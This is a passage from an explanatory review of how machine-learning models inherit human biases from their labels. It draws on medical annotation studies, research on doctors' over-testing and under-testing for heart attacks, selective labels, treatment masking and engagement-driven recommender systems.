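Several differences could explain why consensus helped here and not in intensive care. Wong and colleagues had over 300 times as many examples, and their experts gave yes-or-no answers instead of choosing among five grades. The experts also gave the same answer more than 90 per cent of the time when they saw an image again after six months. But Wong and colleagues judged every network against the experts' opinions, so a bias shared by all five experts would have counted as correct.

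Their study also shows how a consensus rule can introduce its own bias. Of the images that at least one expert marked as containing a cored plaque (one of the three kinds of deposit), 44 per cent were marked by only one expert and 11 per cent by all five. A developer who requires one mark therefore gets about nine times as many positive labels as one who requires five. Requiring two marks gave the best results, but that number may not suit another group of experts or another disease.

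### Planted errors in chest X-rays

A hospital's own labels mix bias with random error. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, separated the two by adding errors to labels they assumed were correct. They trained an image-recognition network on chest X-rays of children, 500 with pneumonia and 500 without, and tested it on another 624 images with their original labels.

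Hibi and colleagues introduced errors into between 5 and 25 per cent of all the training labels. In the random condition, they switched equal shares of both kinds of label. In the two systematic conditions, they switched labels in one direction only, marking healthy children as ill in one and ill children as healthy in the other. When 25 per cent of all labels were wrong, the random condition had false-alarm and miss rates of 25 per cent, while the condition with only false alarms had a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent and a miss rate of zero.

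Hibi and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen ill child higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For each extra percentage point of wrong labels, AUC fell by about 0.50 points when the errors were false alarms, 0.45 when they were misses and 0.43 when they were random. These differences were not statistically significant.

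A systematic bias could still be worse than random error. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, whereas a bias that is the same for every case shifts the threshold for calling a child ill. Two models could therefore have the same AUC even if one called nearly every child ill. The study does not report how often its models raised false alarms, so we cannot tell from it whether any of them did this.

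Hibi and colleagues attribute the fall in AUC mainly to overfitting, in which the network memorises its 1,000 training images and their labels, including the wrong ones, instead of learning what pneumonia looks like. To counter this, they trained a second network with a penalty for producing different outputs for two randomly flipped copies of the same image. Its AUC was 75 to 84 per cent, compared with 65 to 79 per cent for the ordinary network.

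With the penalty, AUC fell by 0.37 points for each percentage point of false alarms, 0.12 for misses and 0.06 for random errors. That suggests the penalty worked less well on false alarms, but five training runs per setting were too few to confirm a difference. The description of the method is also inconsistent about whether the researchers tuned the penalty on correct labels, which a hospital might not have.

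Hibi and colleagues considered a dataset divided among several readers, only some of whom are biased. They think a bias shared by all readers would be "near impossible" to correct by training, and expect the resulting model to be "accurate but biased".

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a related experiment that mislabelled 25 per cent of the ill patients in one group as healthy and left the other group's labels alone. Models trained on these labels mostly still diagnosed the affected group correctly, because they had learned what the disease looks like from the other patients. The theory behind the experiment predicts that the damage depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. By the same reasoning, a biased radiologist would do less harm by labelling a random share of a hospital's scans than by labelling every scan from one machine, because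 a model could learn to recognise that machine's images and apply the radiologist's bias to them.

### Evidence from real annotations

Clinical labels often contain errors that lean in one direction. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, says that asymmetric errors are more common than uniform ones in cancer datasets. Shared instructions do not always remove such errors. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, annotators at several hospitals marked the same points on heart scans under a common protocol, but some systematic differences between hospitals remained.

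Whether a model takes on its annotator's bias seems to vary with the task. *Uncertainty-aware automatic TNM staging classification* describes a model trained on one annotator's labels to read lung-cancer scan reports. On new reports, the model agreed more with that annotator than with a second one on whether the cancer had spread to other organs (κ of 0.81 versus 0.75) and on whether the report expressed uncertainty (0.56 versus 0.46). It agreed about equally with both on the tumour itself and the lymph nodes.

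Other models do not consistently agree best with the annotator who labelled their training data. *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection* trained a model on one annotator's marks of multiple sclerosis lesions. Its median F1 score, which combines the share of lesions found with the share of detections that were right, was 0.615 against that annotator's own marks and 0.667 against an expert consensus. The breast-cancer tissue model in *Fully automatic HER2 tissue segmentation for interpretable HER2 scoring* did not consistently agree more closely with its main annotator than with others. One explanation is that an annotator's random slips average out during training. However, agreement scores do not show the direction of the errors, so a model could match the consensus more closely overall and still make too many false alarms.

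In *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma*, Modanwal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained models on one radiologist's outlines of childhood liver tumours, using 56 CT scans and 50 MRI scans. They then measured whether the tumour volumes drawn by the radiologist and by the models were larger or smaller than those from a consensus of three annotators. On CT scans, the radiologist tended to draw tumours too large, but the model drew them too small. On MRI scans, both drew them too small. The CT result is evidence that models don't simply inherit a clinician's leanings, although the radiologist was also one of the three annotators behind the consensus, which would make any bias in the radiologist's outlines look smaller.

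When two groups of experts disagree, it is hard to tell which group's labels are biased. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked a radiologist and two trainees to regrade 50 knee X-rays from a public dataset for arthritis. Of the 25 knees labelled healthy in the dataset, the panel judged five arthritic and 14 borderline. Of the 25 labelled arthritic, it judged nine borderline and none healthy. This pattern suggests that the original labels tend to miss disease, but the panel may simply have graded more severely. Its members also agreed poorly among themselves (Fleiss' κ = 0.181).

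A model trained on other X-rays from the same dataset did not clearly share that tendency. It classified three of the five disputed arthritic knees as arthritic, contradicting the original labels. But the researchers had chosen the 50 images to include a set number of the model's errors in each direction, so the sample cannot show which way the model usually errs.

The model did pass on the dataset's conventions in another way. Baltay and colleagues had 51 secondary-school students judge the knees before and after seeing the model's answer. Measured against the original labels, seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on the 23 knees that the panel found borderline, but by only 2.5 points on the rest. The panel could not say what the right answer was for the borderline knees, so much of the apparent improvement was students moving towards the dataset's way of settling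 doubtful cases.

No published study appears to have measured action bias in clinical annotations and then tested whether a model learned it. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) names clinicians' cognitive biases as a source of bad labels and recommends consensus labelling, which would not remove a bias the clinicians share. Annotation may also be the wrong place to look for action bias, because a radiologist marking a tumour on a stored scan is not choosing between treating the patient and waiting, unlike a doctor ordering a test or starting a drug.

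## What does a model learn from doctors' past decisions?

A model trained on hospital records learns when doctors act, which depends only partly on who is ill. The records mostly store doctors' actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or entering a diagnosis code. Obermeyer's lecture slides, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (2023), therefore treat "what is a heart attack?" as a question about data, because a developer has to choose which recorded variable the model will predict.

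### Strokes that reach the record

Before a stroke appears in a patient's record, the patient has to notice the symptoms and go to hospital, and a doctor has to suspect a stroke, test for it and enter the diagnosis. A model that predicts recorded strokes therefore predicts the combined result of all these steps.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used emergency-department records to demonstrate the problem. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict future strokes from patients' demographic details and their diagnoses over the previous year. An earlier stroke was the strongest predictor, and a history of cardiovascular disease was also among the top six, as a doctor would expect. The other four were accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis.

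These four have little obvious connection with the brain's blood supply, but they all appear in the records of people who see doctors readily. Someone who goes for screening, or has a doctor look at a blocked nose, is probably also quicker to go to hospital with a numb arm. Suppose one group of 1,000 people uses health care often and another group of 1,000 uses it less. Each group has 20 strokes, but doctors diagnose 18 in the first group and 10 in the second. A model trained on the records would put the risk at 1.8 per cent in the first group and 1.0 per cent in the second, although it is 2 per cent in both. If a hospital offered preventive care to the patients with the highest predicted risk, it would favour those who already receive the most care.

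The regression does not show how much of each association comes from care-seeking. Measuring that would require knowing about the strokes doctors missed, which are not in the records.

### Heart attacks and the decision to test

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of heart attacks, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019, last revised 2023) came closer to measuring missed illness by following patients whom doctors had decided not to test. They used data from 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They left out patients aged 80 or over and those already too ill to benefit from invasive treatment.

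Doctors at the hospital had two ways to look for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A stress test monitors the heart while it works harder than usual. In catheterisation, a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, which is definitive but costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause a stroke or kidney failure. Doctors used one or both tests after 2.9 per cent of visits, and 14.6 per cent of the patients they tested then had a stent (a metal tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if one of these treatments followed.

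They trained a model on three-quarters of the patients to predict which tests would be positive, using 16,405 variables that doctors could have known at the start of the visit. On the remaining patients, the model separated useful tests from useless ones well. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1 per cent of tests were positive, compared with 55 per cent in the highest tenth.

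Overall, the tests cost $89,714 for each year of life gained, which is within a common limit of $150,000. But the figure was $1,352,466 for the lowest-risk fifth of patients and only $46,017 for the highest-risk fifth, and 62 per cent of the tests were not worth their cost at that limit. An action bias would produce this kind of over-testing, but fees for each test could too.

### Selective labels

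The model also predicted a high risk for many patients whom doctors had not tested. Even in the top risk group, doctors tested only 38.3 per cent of patients. This could mean that doctors miss many heart attacks, or that they have information that the model lacks.

Medical records contain test results only for patients whom doctors chose to test, so they don't directly show what tests would have found in the others. This problem is known as selective labels. Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive with the same complaint. Doctors notice that 200 of them look grey and sweaty but don't record it, and 40 per cent of these patients have a blockage. Of the 800 who look well, 2 per cent have one. Doctors test only the 200 and find 80 blockages. A model trained on these results and given only the complaint learns that 40 per cent of such patients have a blockage. It therefore predicts 320 blockages among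 the 800 untested patients, when only 16 have one.

Counting every untested patient as healthy creates the opposite error. If doctors never test people who come in with nausea, a model trained on these labels learns that nausea never signals a heart attack.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs of the first error in their own model. Doctors had found 266 positive tests among the patients kept back for evaluation. The model's predictions implied another 2,738 among untested high-risk patients, which the researchers considered implausible. They then trained a version that also used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which the doctors had seen but the first model had not been given. The predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had been making good use of the information in the ECGs.

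### Judging untested patients by what happened later

To find out whether doctors were still missing heart attacks, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days, when an untreated blockage often does serious harm. They counted delayed diagnoses confirmed by a blood test, dangerous heart rhythms, and deaths. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2 per cent.

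The rate across all eligible untested patients was 1.1 per cent, so testing everyone would make no sense. But it was 15.6 per cent in the highest-risk group, which contained 0.15 per cent of untested patients, and 6.8 per cent in the next group, which contained 0.75 per cent. Together, the groups whose rate was clearly above the threshold made up 6.9 per cent of untested patients.

Doctors had spotted some of the risk in these untested patients, but not all of it. If they had recognised the danger and judged a patient too frail for treatment, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and guides other care. Yet 4.3 per cent of high-risk patients who had neither an ECG nor a test for a blockage had an adverse event, compared with 7.5 per cent of all high-risk untested patients.

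Deaths from any cause count as events, so other illnesses could explain part of these rates. A natural experiment gives more direct evidence. Triage nurses influence what the doctor hears about a patient, and some shifts test more than others. The shift a patient gets depends mostly on arrival time. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients on shifts with different testing rates, adjusting for the hour, day and season and for predicted risk. For each patient, they calculated the shift's testing rate from its other patients, so that the patient's own test could not affect it.

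On average, patients on high-testing shifts did no better. But in the highest-risk fifth, patients who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were less likely to die within a year than those on the lowest-testing ones. The difference is given as 2.5 percentage points, or 32 per cent, in the paper's introduction and as 2.6 points, or 34 per cent, in its results section.

The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size, which is hard to attribute to testing alone. On the quarter of shifts with the most testing, 32.3 per cent of the highest-risk patients were tested, compared with 5.8 per cent on the quarter with the least. A 2.5-point fall in mortality across that gap means roughly one death prevented for every ten extra tests. Suppose that half of those tests found a blockage and that treatment prevented a quarter of the resulting deaths, in line with the 25 per cent reduction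 in harm assumed in the study's cost calculations. Untreated blockages would then have to kill about three in four patients within a year. The estimate may be too high, or attentive triage teams may also help these patients in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general should have helped lower-risk patients too. That is reasonable, but the sickest patients may gain most from attentive staff.

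The amount of under-testing is also uncertain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's estimate of missing tests ranges from 15.6 to 99.5 per cent of the number doctors performed, depending on which patients they assumed would benefit. They found both errors again in insurance claims from 4.4 million Medicare visits nationwide, where they classed 52.6 per cent of tests as over-testing and estimated under-testing to be at least 17.9 per cent of the number tested. They could not repeat the natural experiment because those records had no shift times.

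### Too simple a picture of risk

Mullainathan and Obermeyer built risk models with different numbers of variables and checked how well each one predicted test results and doctors' decisions to test. The best model of test results used 224 variables, while the model that best matched doctors' decisions used only 49. The extra information in the larger model helped predict which tests would be positive, but had no detectable relation to whom doctors chose to test. Doctors gave mostly sensible weights to the 49 variables but seem to have neglected the rest, which may explain how they make both errors at once.

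Chest pain was an exception. It does raise the chance of a blockage, but doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain than other patients with the same predicted risk. One explanation is salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out. Doctors did overweight symptoms in general and, to a lesser extent, demographic details such as age and sex. They underweighted past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

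Another explanation is that doctors respond to how typical a symptom is of heart attacks. To measure this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer divided the symptom's frequency among patients with a blockage by its frequency among patients without one. If 30 per cent of patients with a blockage have a symptom and 5 per cent of the others do, the ratio is 6. But if only 1 patient in 100 has a blockage, a patient with that symptom has only about a 6 per cent chance of having one. A doctor who responds to the ratio and neglects how rare blockages are will overestimate the risk. In the hospital's data, nine symptoms had a ratio above 1. Some, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, are common among emergency patients, while others, such as being found unresponsive, are rare. Once the researchers accounted for these nine, symptoms as a whole had no significant additional effect on testing.

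Records of decisions alone could not have shown any of this. As with the invented doctors who overreacted to chest pain, the same decisions would also make sense if the patients really did need more tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could separate the two explanations because they also had test results. They still call their evidence on the psychology suggestive, because a doctor may notice something about a patient with chest pain that nobody records.

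### Why fewer tests would not repair an imitating model

Action bias alone does not describe these doctors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer make the reason precise with a simple model of the decision. For a test that makes no mistakes, their rule for when a doctor should test reduces to

b(x) > c / (G − s)

where b(x) is the true chance of a blockage in a patient with features x, c is the cost of the test, G is the benefit of treating a blockage and s is the cost of treatment. The doctor actually tests when

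h(x) > (c − ν) / (G − s)

where h(x) is the doctor's own estimate of the chance and ν, the Greek letter nu, is any extra benefit the doctor gets from testing. In the paper the example is a fee, but an action bias would enter the formula in the same place.

Suppose that c is 1 and G − s is 20, so the right threshold is 5 per cent. If ν is 0.6, the doctor's threshold is 2 per cent. This doctor wastes tests on patients whose risk is between 2 and 5 per cent but tests everyone above 5 per cent. A doctor who both over-tests and under-tests must therefore misjudge some patients' risk.

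If doctors' only fault were a low threshold, the developer of a model trained to imitate their decisions could raise the model's threshold and keep its ranking of patients. But if doctors rank patients wrongly, so will the model. The hospital's shifts give an idea of what a higher threshold would do.

| Share of patients tested | Lowest-testing quarter of shifts | Highest-testing quarter of shifts |
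|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk patients | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Highest-risk patients | 5.8% | 32.3% |

The lowest-testing shifts tested 87 per cent fewer low-risk patients than the highest-testing shifts, but also 82 per cent fewer high-risk patients. They cut useful tests almost as much as wasteful ones. The comparison with a model is inexact, because a shift has no adjustable threshold, but a model trained to imitate doctors' decisions would rank patients' risk in much the same way as the doctors do.

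In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's cautious simulation of better testing, the number of tests falls by 47 per cent, and 29 per cent of the remaining tests go to patients whom doctors do not currently test. For every 100 tests it now performs, the hospital would drop about 62 and add about 16. A model that imitates doctors' decisions cannot produce both the cuts and the additions with a single threshold.

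Scans for blood clots in the lungs show a similar pattern. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, found that doctors did not direct scans to the patients at highest risk, which reduced the share of positive scans by a third. They estimated that scanning the wrong patients cost more than scanning too many.

Besides action bias and fees, low diagnostic skill can lead doctors to test often. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) models radiologists who differ in both skill and preferences. In the model, a less skilled radiologist who knows that his readings are unreliable may lower his threshold to miss fewer cases. If a developer mistook this caution for a bias and removed it, the readings would still be unreliable and more cases would be missed.

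A developer could instead choose more carefully which doctors the model learns to imitate. In the heart-attack study, more experienced doctors tested less on average and matched their tests better to patients' risk. This is only a correlation, and experienced doctors may also overreact to chest pain.

### Outcomes as targets, and treatment masking

The more thorough remedy is to train the model to predict what happens to patients instead of what doctors decide. This works best when an illness eventually becomes apparent. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, used later records to find strokes that doctors had at first misdiagnosed. They compared doctors' testing decisions in Florida with a model's predictions of stroke risk. Doctors missed strokes roughly twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients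 less often. A model trained on the original diagnoses would have underestimated how often Black patients had strokes.

Training a model on outcomes can also mislead it, because successful treatment hides the danger that prompted it. This problem is called treatment masking. Suppose that 100 patients have an infection that would kill 50 of them, and that doctors treat them all and save 45. Another 100 have a milder infection, receive no treatment, and 8 die. A model trained to predict death would give the first group a risk of 5 per cent and the second a risk of 8 per cent. If the hospital then treated only patients with high scores, it would withhold treatment from the first group and many of them would die. Mullainathan and Obermeyer largely avoided this problem because they counted adverse events only in untested patients, whom doctors would not have given a stent.

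To deal with masking more generally, a model has to estimate each patient's outcome both with and without treatment, but the records show only one of the two. The usual solution is to compare treated and untreated patients with similar records. This requires that some patients of each kind were treated and some were not, and that nothing unrecorded influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Statisticians call the second condition ignorability.

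Ignorability often fails in hospitals because doctors respond to signs that the records leave out. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them look very ill. Of those 50, 40 per cent would die without treatment and 20 per cent with it. Of the 50 who look well, 4 per cent would die without treatment and 2 per cent with it. If doctors treat only the patients who look ill, the records show that 20 per cent of treated patients died and 4 per cent of untreated ones. The treatment halves the risk of death for everybody, but it appears to multiply that risk by five, even though the doctors have no bias.

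### Outcomes that are themselves mismeasured

Even a model that estimates both outcomes may learn from a faulty record of them. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that selected patients for a programme of extra care, using medical costs as a proxy for medical need. A well-known audit had already criticised this proxy. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed its errors separately for patients inside and outside the programme.

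| Patients | False-alarm rate (a) | Miss rate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 37% | 38% |
| Outside the programme | 37% | 39% |
| In the programme | 64% | 13% |

The researchers consider the difference consistent with closer supervision, which raises a patient's costs even when the underlying need is the same. Their model of the errors is the formula for a "treat" label with separate rates for each treatment option t:

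chance of a recorded "yes" = aₜ + (1 − aₜ − mₜ)ηₜ(x)

where ηₜ(x) is the true chance of need for a patient with features x under option t. For a patient with an even chance of need, the proxy reads "yes" 49 per cent of the time outside the programme and about 76 per cent of the time inside it. Correcting the second figure with the error rates for the whole population would put the patient's chance of need at about 154 per cent, which is impossible.

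Guerdan and colleagues' method trains a separate model for each option. It first estimates the two error rates from the lowest and highest predicted chances of a "yes". A patient who certainly has no need can get a "yes" only through a false alarm, so the lowest chance gives aₜ. A patient who certainly has a need gets a "yes" unless the need is missed, so the highest chance gives 1 − mₜ.

The next step deals with the fact that doctors did not choose patients for the programme at random. The method weights each patient by

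P(option t) / P(option t for patients with features x).

If half of all patients joined the programme but only a tenth of young patients did, each young participant counts five times. This weighting makes the participants resemble the whole population. Finally, the method trains the model with a loss corrected for the error rates, which builds on a correction by Natarajan and colleagues. Guerdan and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold and the error rates are right, the weighted and corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the true outcomes.

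They tested the method on partly simulated data from randomised trials in health care and employment. The results supported the combined correction, while models that corrected only for measurement error or only for treatment effects had considerable reliability problems. Because part of the data was simulated, they could compare predictions with known answers, which a hospital usually cannot do.

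The method's assumptions limit what it can do about behavioural bias. It assumes that error rates are the same for all patients under the same option, which would not hold if doctors overreact to chest pain in particular. The basic way of estimating these rates also needs some patients whose need is certain. If the neediest patients outside the programme had only an 80 per cent chance of need, the estimated miss rate would be 44 per cent instead of 39. Guerdan and colleagues let developers use other assumptions about known cases if they suit the setting better, but somebody who knows the proxy has to supply them. The method also assumes ignorability.

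### Learning a treatment policy

In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025), Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues set out a procedure for learning treatment recommendations from hospital records when ignorability is in doubt. They applied it to patients with acute heart failure who develop a kidney injury in hospital. Doctors must decide how much diuretic to give these patients. Diuretics relieve congestion by removing fluid, but removing too much can leave the organs short of blood.

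A model trained to imitate doctors would learn the choice they usually make. Gutman and colleagues instead estimate how a patient's expected outcome would differ between two options. They calculate a range for this difference that allows for limited data and for a chosen amount of unrecorded influence on the doctors' decisions. If the range runs from 1 to 6 points of benefit, for example, the system recommends the treatment. If it runs from 2 points of harm to 6 points of benefit, the system makes no recommendation and leaves the choice to the doctor.

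More records narrow the part of the range that comes from limited data, but the part that comes from unrecorded influences shrinks only if the hospital starts recording those influences. Gutman and colleagues stress that no test on the data can confirm ignorability. The developer has to decide how much hidden influence is plausible, and can reduce the guesswork by finding out exactly what doctors knew when they made the decision.

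Gutman and colleagues report that their recommendations could improve outcomes over current practice. Estimating that improvement from records requires the same assumptions as learning the recommendations, because the records do not show how patients would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. A randomised trial would be a stronger test. Withholding uncertain recommendations makes the system safer, but it leaves those cases to doctors, whose bias towards action or omission may have the most influence where the evidence favours neither option.

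## What do clicks and viewing time teach a recommender about its users?

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or posts to show each person and learns from how people react. Like a model trained on hospital records, it learns from decisions that people made for their own reasons. But its earlier choices also shape the data it learns from next, so its records mix users' biases with the effects of its own selection.

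### How a small bias fills a feed

Suppose that a reader is, on reflection, equally glad to have read agreeable and challenging articles. But because of confirmation bias, she clicks on 30 per cent of the agreeable articles she sees and only 20 per cent of the challenging ones. A simple recommender shows her 1,000 articles a week. In the first week, half are of each kind. After that, it divides each week's articles in proportion to her clicks the week before.

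| Week | Agreeable shown | Challenging shown | Clicks on agreeable | Clicks on challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 180 | 80 |
| 4 | 771 | 229 | 231 | 46 |
| 7 | 919 | 81 | 276 | 16 |

The ratio of agreeable to challenging articles in the feed grows by half every week, although the reader's bias never changes. When the feed reaches 900 agreeable and 100 challenging articles, she clicks on 270 agreeable articles and 20 challenging ones. A developer who took clicks as a measure of taste would conclude that the reader likes agreeable articles 13.5 times as much. But she is only 1.5 times as likely to click on an agreeable article, and the rest of the difference arises because the recommender showed her 9 times as many of them.

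The click rates here are invented, and the experiments by Knobloch-Westerwick and Meng and by Tian and colleagues gave different results on how strongly agreement affects what people read. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) builds the bias into simulated users. Raising one parameter strengthens the bias, which makes users more likely to give positive feedback, and less likely to give negative feedback, on items that match their existing tastes. Such a simulation can show the consequences of a given bias, but it cannot measure how strong the bias is in real users. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) also study the loop between ranking and behaviour theoretically, and connect popularity-based ranking with misinformation and polarisation.

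### Inverse propensity weighting

A user who has not clicked on an item may not be interested in it or may never have seen it. The overview *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) calls this problem exposure bias. A common correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the chance that the recommender showed the item. Guerdan and colleagues used the same principle to weight patients.

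Suppose the site has 1,000 articles of each kind, and the recommender showed the reader 90 per cent of the agreeable ones and 10 per cent of the challenging ones. Dividing her clicks by these shares turns her 270 clicks on agreeable articles into 270/0.9 = 300, and her 20 clicks on challenging articles into 20/0.1 = 200. We would expect these numbers of clicks if she had seen all 2,000 articles.

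The correction removes the effect of exposure but not the reader's own bias. She values the two kinds of article equally, so a measure of what she values would be 300 to 300. The correction may not stop the feed from narrowing either. If the recommender ranks articles by their corrected click rates and shows only the top 1,000, every article in the feed will be agreeable, because agreeable articles have a click rate of 30 per cent and the others have 20.

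The weights also make the estimate less stable. Each click on a challenging article now counts as ten, so if chance gives the reader 24 such clicks instead of 20, the corrected total rises from 200 to 240. An article that the recommender never shows has no clicks to reweight. People also pay more attention to items near the top of the page, whether or not those items suit them better, so an article can be shown without being seen.

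A platform can record what it displayed, but outside researchers often have to estimate it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) assumes that a recommender shows a user more posts from accounts that similar users retweeted in the previous month. Many recommenders plausibly work this way, but the assumption derives exposure from engagement. If it is wrong, researchers can attribute the users' own bias to the recommender, or the recommender's selection to the users.

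### Items that the user never sees

A recommender's choice of which items to show can distort what it learns, even if the user has no bias. In *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020) simulated a user who always labelled items correctly as relevant or irrelevant. They generated 2,000 artificial items in two clusters and trained a simple classifier to tell the clusters apart. In each of 200 rounds, the program picked an item, the user labelled it and the classifier updated.

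Sun and colleagues compared three ways of picking the item. When the program picked at random, or picked items the classifier was least certain about, the classifier's boundary between relevant and irrelevant items approached the true one. When it picked items the classifier already rated as relevant, as a recommender does, the classifier rated fewer and fewer items as relevant over time.

If this filter shows the user an irrelevant item by mistake, she corrects the mistake by labelling the item. If it wrongly rates an item as irrelevant, it doesn't show her the item, so she can't correct the mistake. Sun and colleagues compare this with how people with confirmation bias fail to test whether they are wrong.

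They define the blind spot as the relevant items that the classifier rates as probably irrelevant. With the filter, the blind spot contained 4 per cent of the relevant items in the artificial data and 75 per cent in a similar simulation with real film ratings. Neither figure measures the loop's effect alone. In the artificial data, the blind spot already held about 7 of 200 relevant items, or 3.5 per cent, before the first round. In the film data, the classifier used only each film's genres, which poorly predict whether somebody will like it, so it might have missed many of the relevant films even without the loop.

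In another of their simulations, the user was ten times as likely to label an item if it was relevant. Even when the program picked items at random, the classifier ended up marking more items as relevant than it had at the start. Random selection removes the recommender's influence on the data, but not the bias in which items the user responds to.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Suppose a platform had a complete record of clicks and viewing time, free of exposure bias, and wanted only to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that it could still go wrong by relying on the revealed-preference assumption, which holds that people's choices show what they want. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will take the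 bowl away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user going through a stream of items has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self responds only to the current item. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", it makes the user move on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

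A session therefore begins with items that the reflective self wants. There are 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The user then continues for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the two parts gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

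The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and doesn't if the expected utility is negative. The results below use v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 5.7 | 0, because the user quits | 0 (−0.7 if the user stayed) |

If the platform tested the first two versions on randomly chosen users, it would find that sessions were 27 per cent longer at p = 0.8 and would probably adopt that version, although it gives users a quarter of the utility that the other does. Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when p is 5/6, but the user's utility is then zero. If the platform makes the content more moreish than that, the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why somebody who spends hours on a platform may suddenly delete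 the account.

The platform could also lengthen sessions from 11 to 14 items by finding content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. With p still at 0.5, this would require raising q from 0.9 to about 0.92, and utility would rise from 4 to 5.5. The average session length is 14 in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from this number whether it has helped or harmed its users.

The model assumes that users foresee how long they will stay on the app. A user who believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.85 expects a utility of 4, gets −0.7 and may keep coming back. The platform would then not even have users quitting as a warning. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the ones that matter, which is a value judgement.

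Some evidence suggests that people use social media more than they would choose to on reflection. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, cites an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used Facebook 22 per cent less than before and reported higher well-being. Morewedge and colleagues infer that part of the earlier use was habit.

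### When engagement tracks welfare

If content never makes users continue on impulse and all items are equally valuable, longer sessions mean happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content (more likely to make users continue on impulse), or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both.

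Users can watch more videos and gain less from them even without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose somebody wants to know how to pair earphones with a phone. If good videos are available (v = 3 and q = 0.5), the user watches two on average and gains 4. If the videos are mediocre (v = 1.3 and q = 0.9), the user watches ten on average and gains only 3.

Kleinberg and colleagues also put a limit on how much utility a platform can lose by maximising engagement. The loss is small if no content is very moreish and all content has nearly the same value. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, that values lie within 0.02 of 1.5, and that the best content for the user produces sessions of about ten items. The loss is then at most about 0.5, when the best available utility is about 5. If values can differ from 1.5 by up to 0.2, the limit rises to about 4, which guarantees little. It rises this much because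 small differences in value add up over a long session.

Reducing moreishness does not always help either, because people may enjoy the same things that hook them. Suppose that the average value of an item rises with p, as v = 1.5 + 0.5p, with W and q as before. Utility rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, and then falls to zero near p = 0.9, where sessions are longest. Higher engagement therefore indicates higher utility only until p reaches about 0.55.

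A platform needs information beyond clicks and viewing time to tell whether longer sessions make its users more satisfied. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a sample of users how satisfied they were and checking whether the answers improve as sessions lengthen. A platform can also insert a break into the feed. If many users leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there. Long sessions are also a warning sign when the number of users is falling.

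### Twitter's engagement ranking

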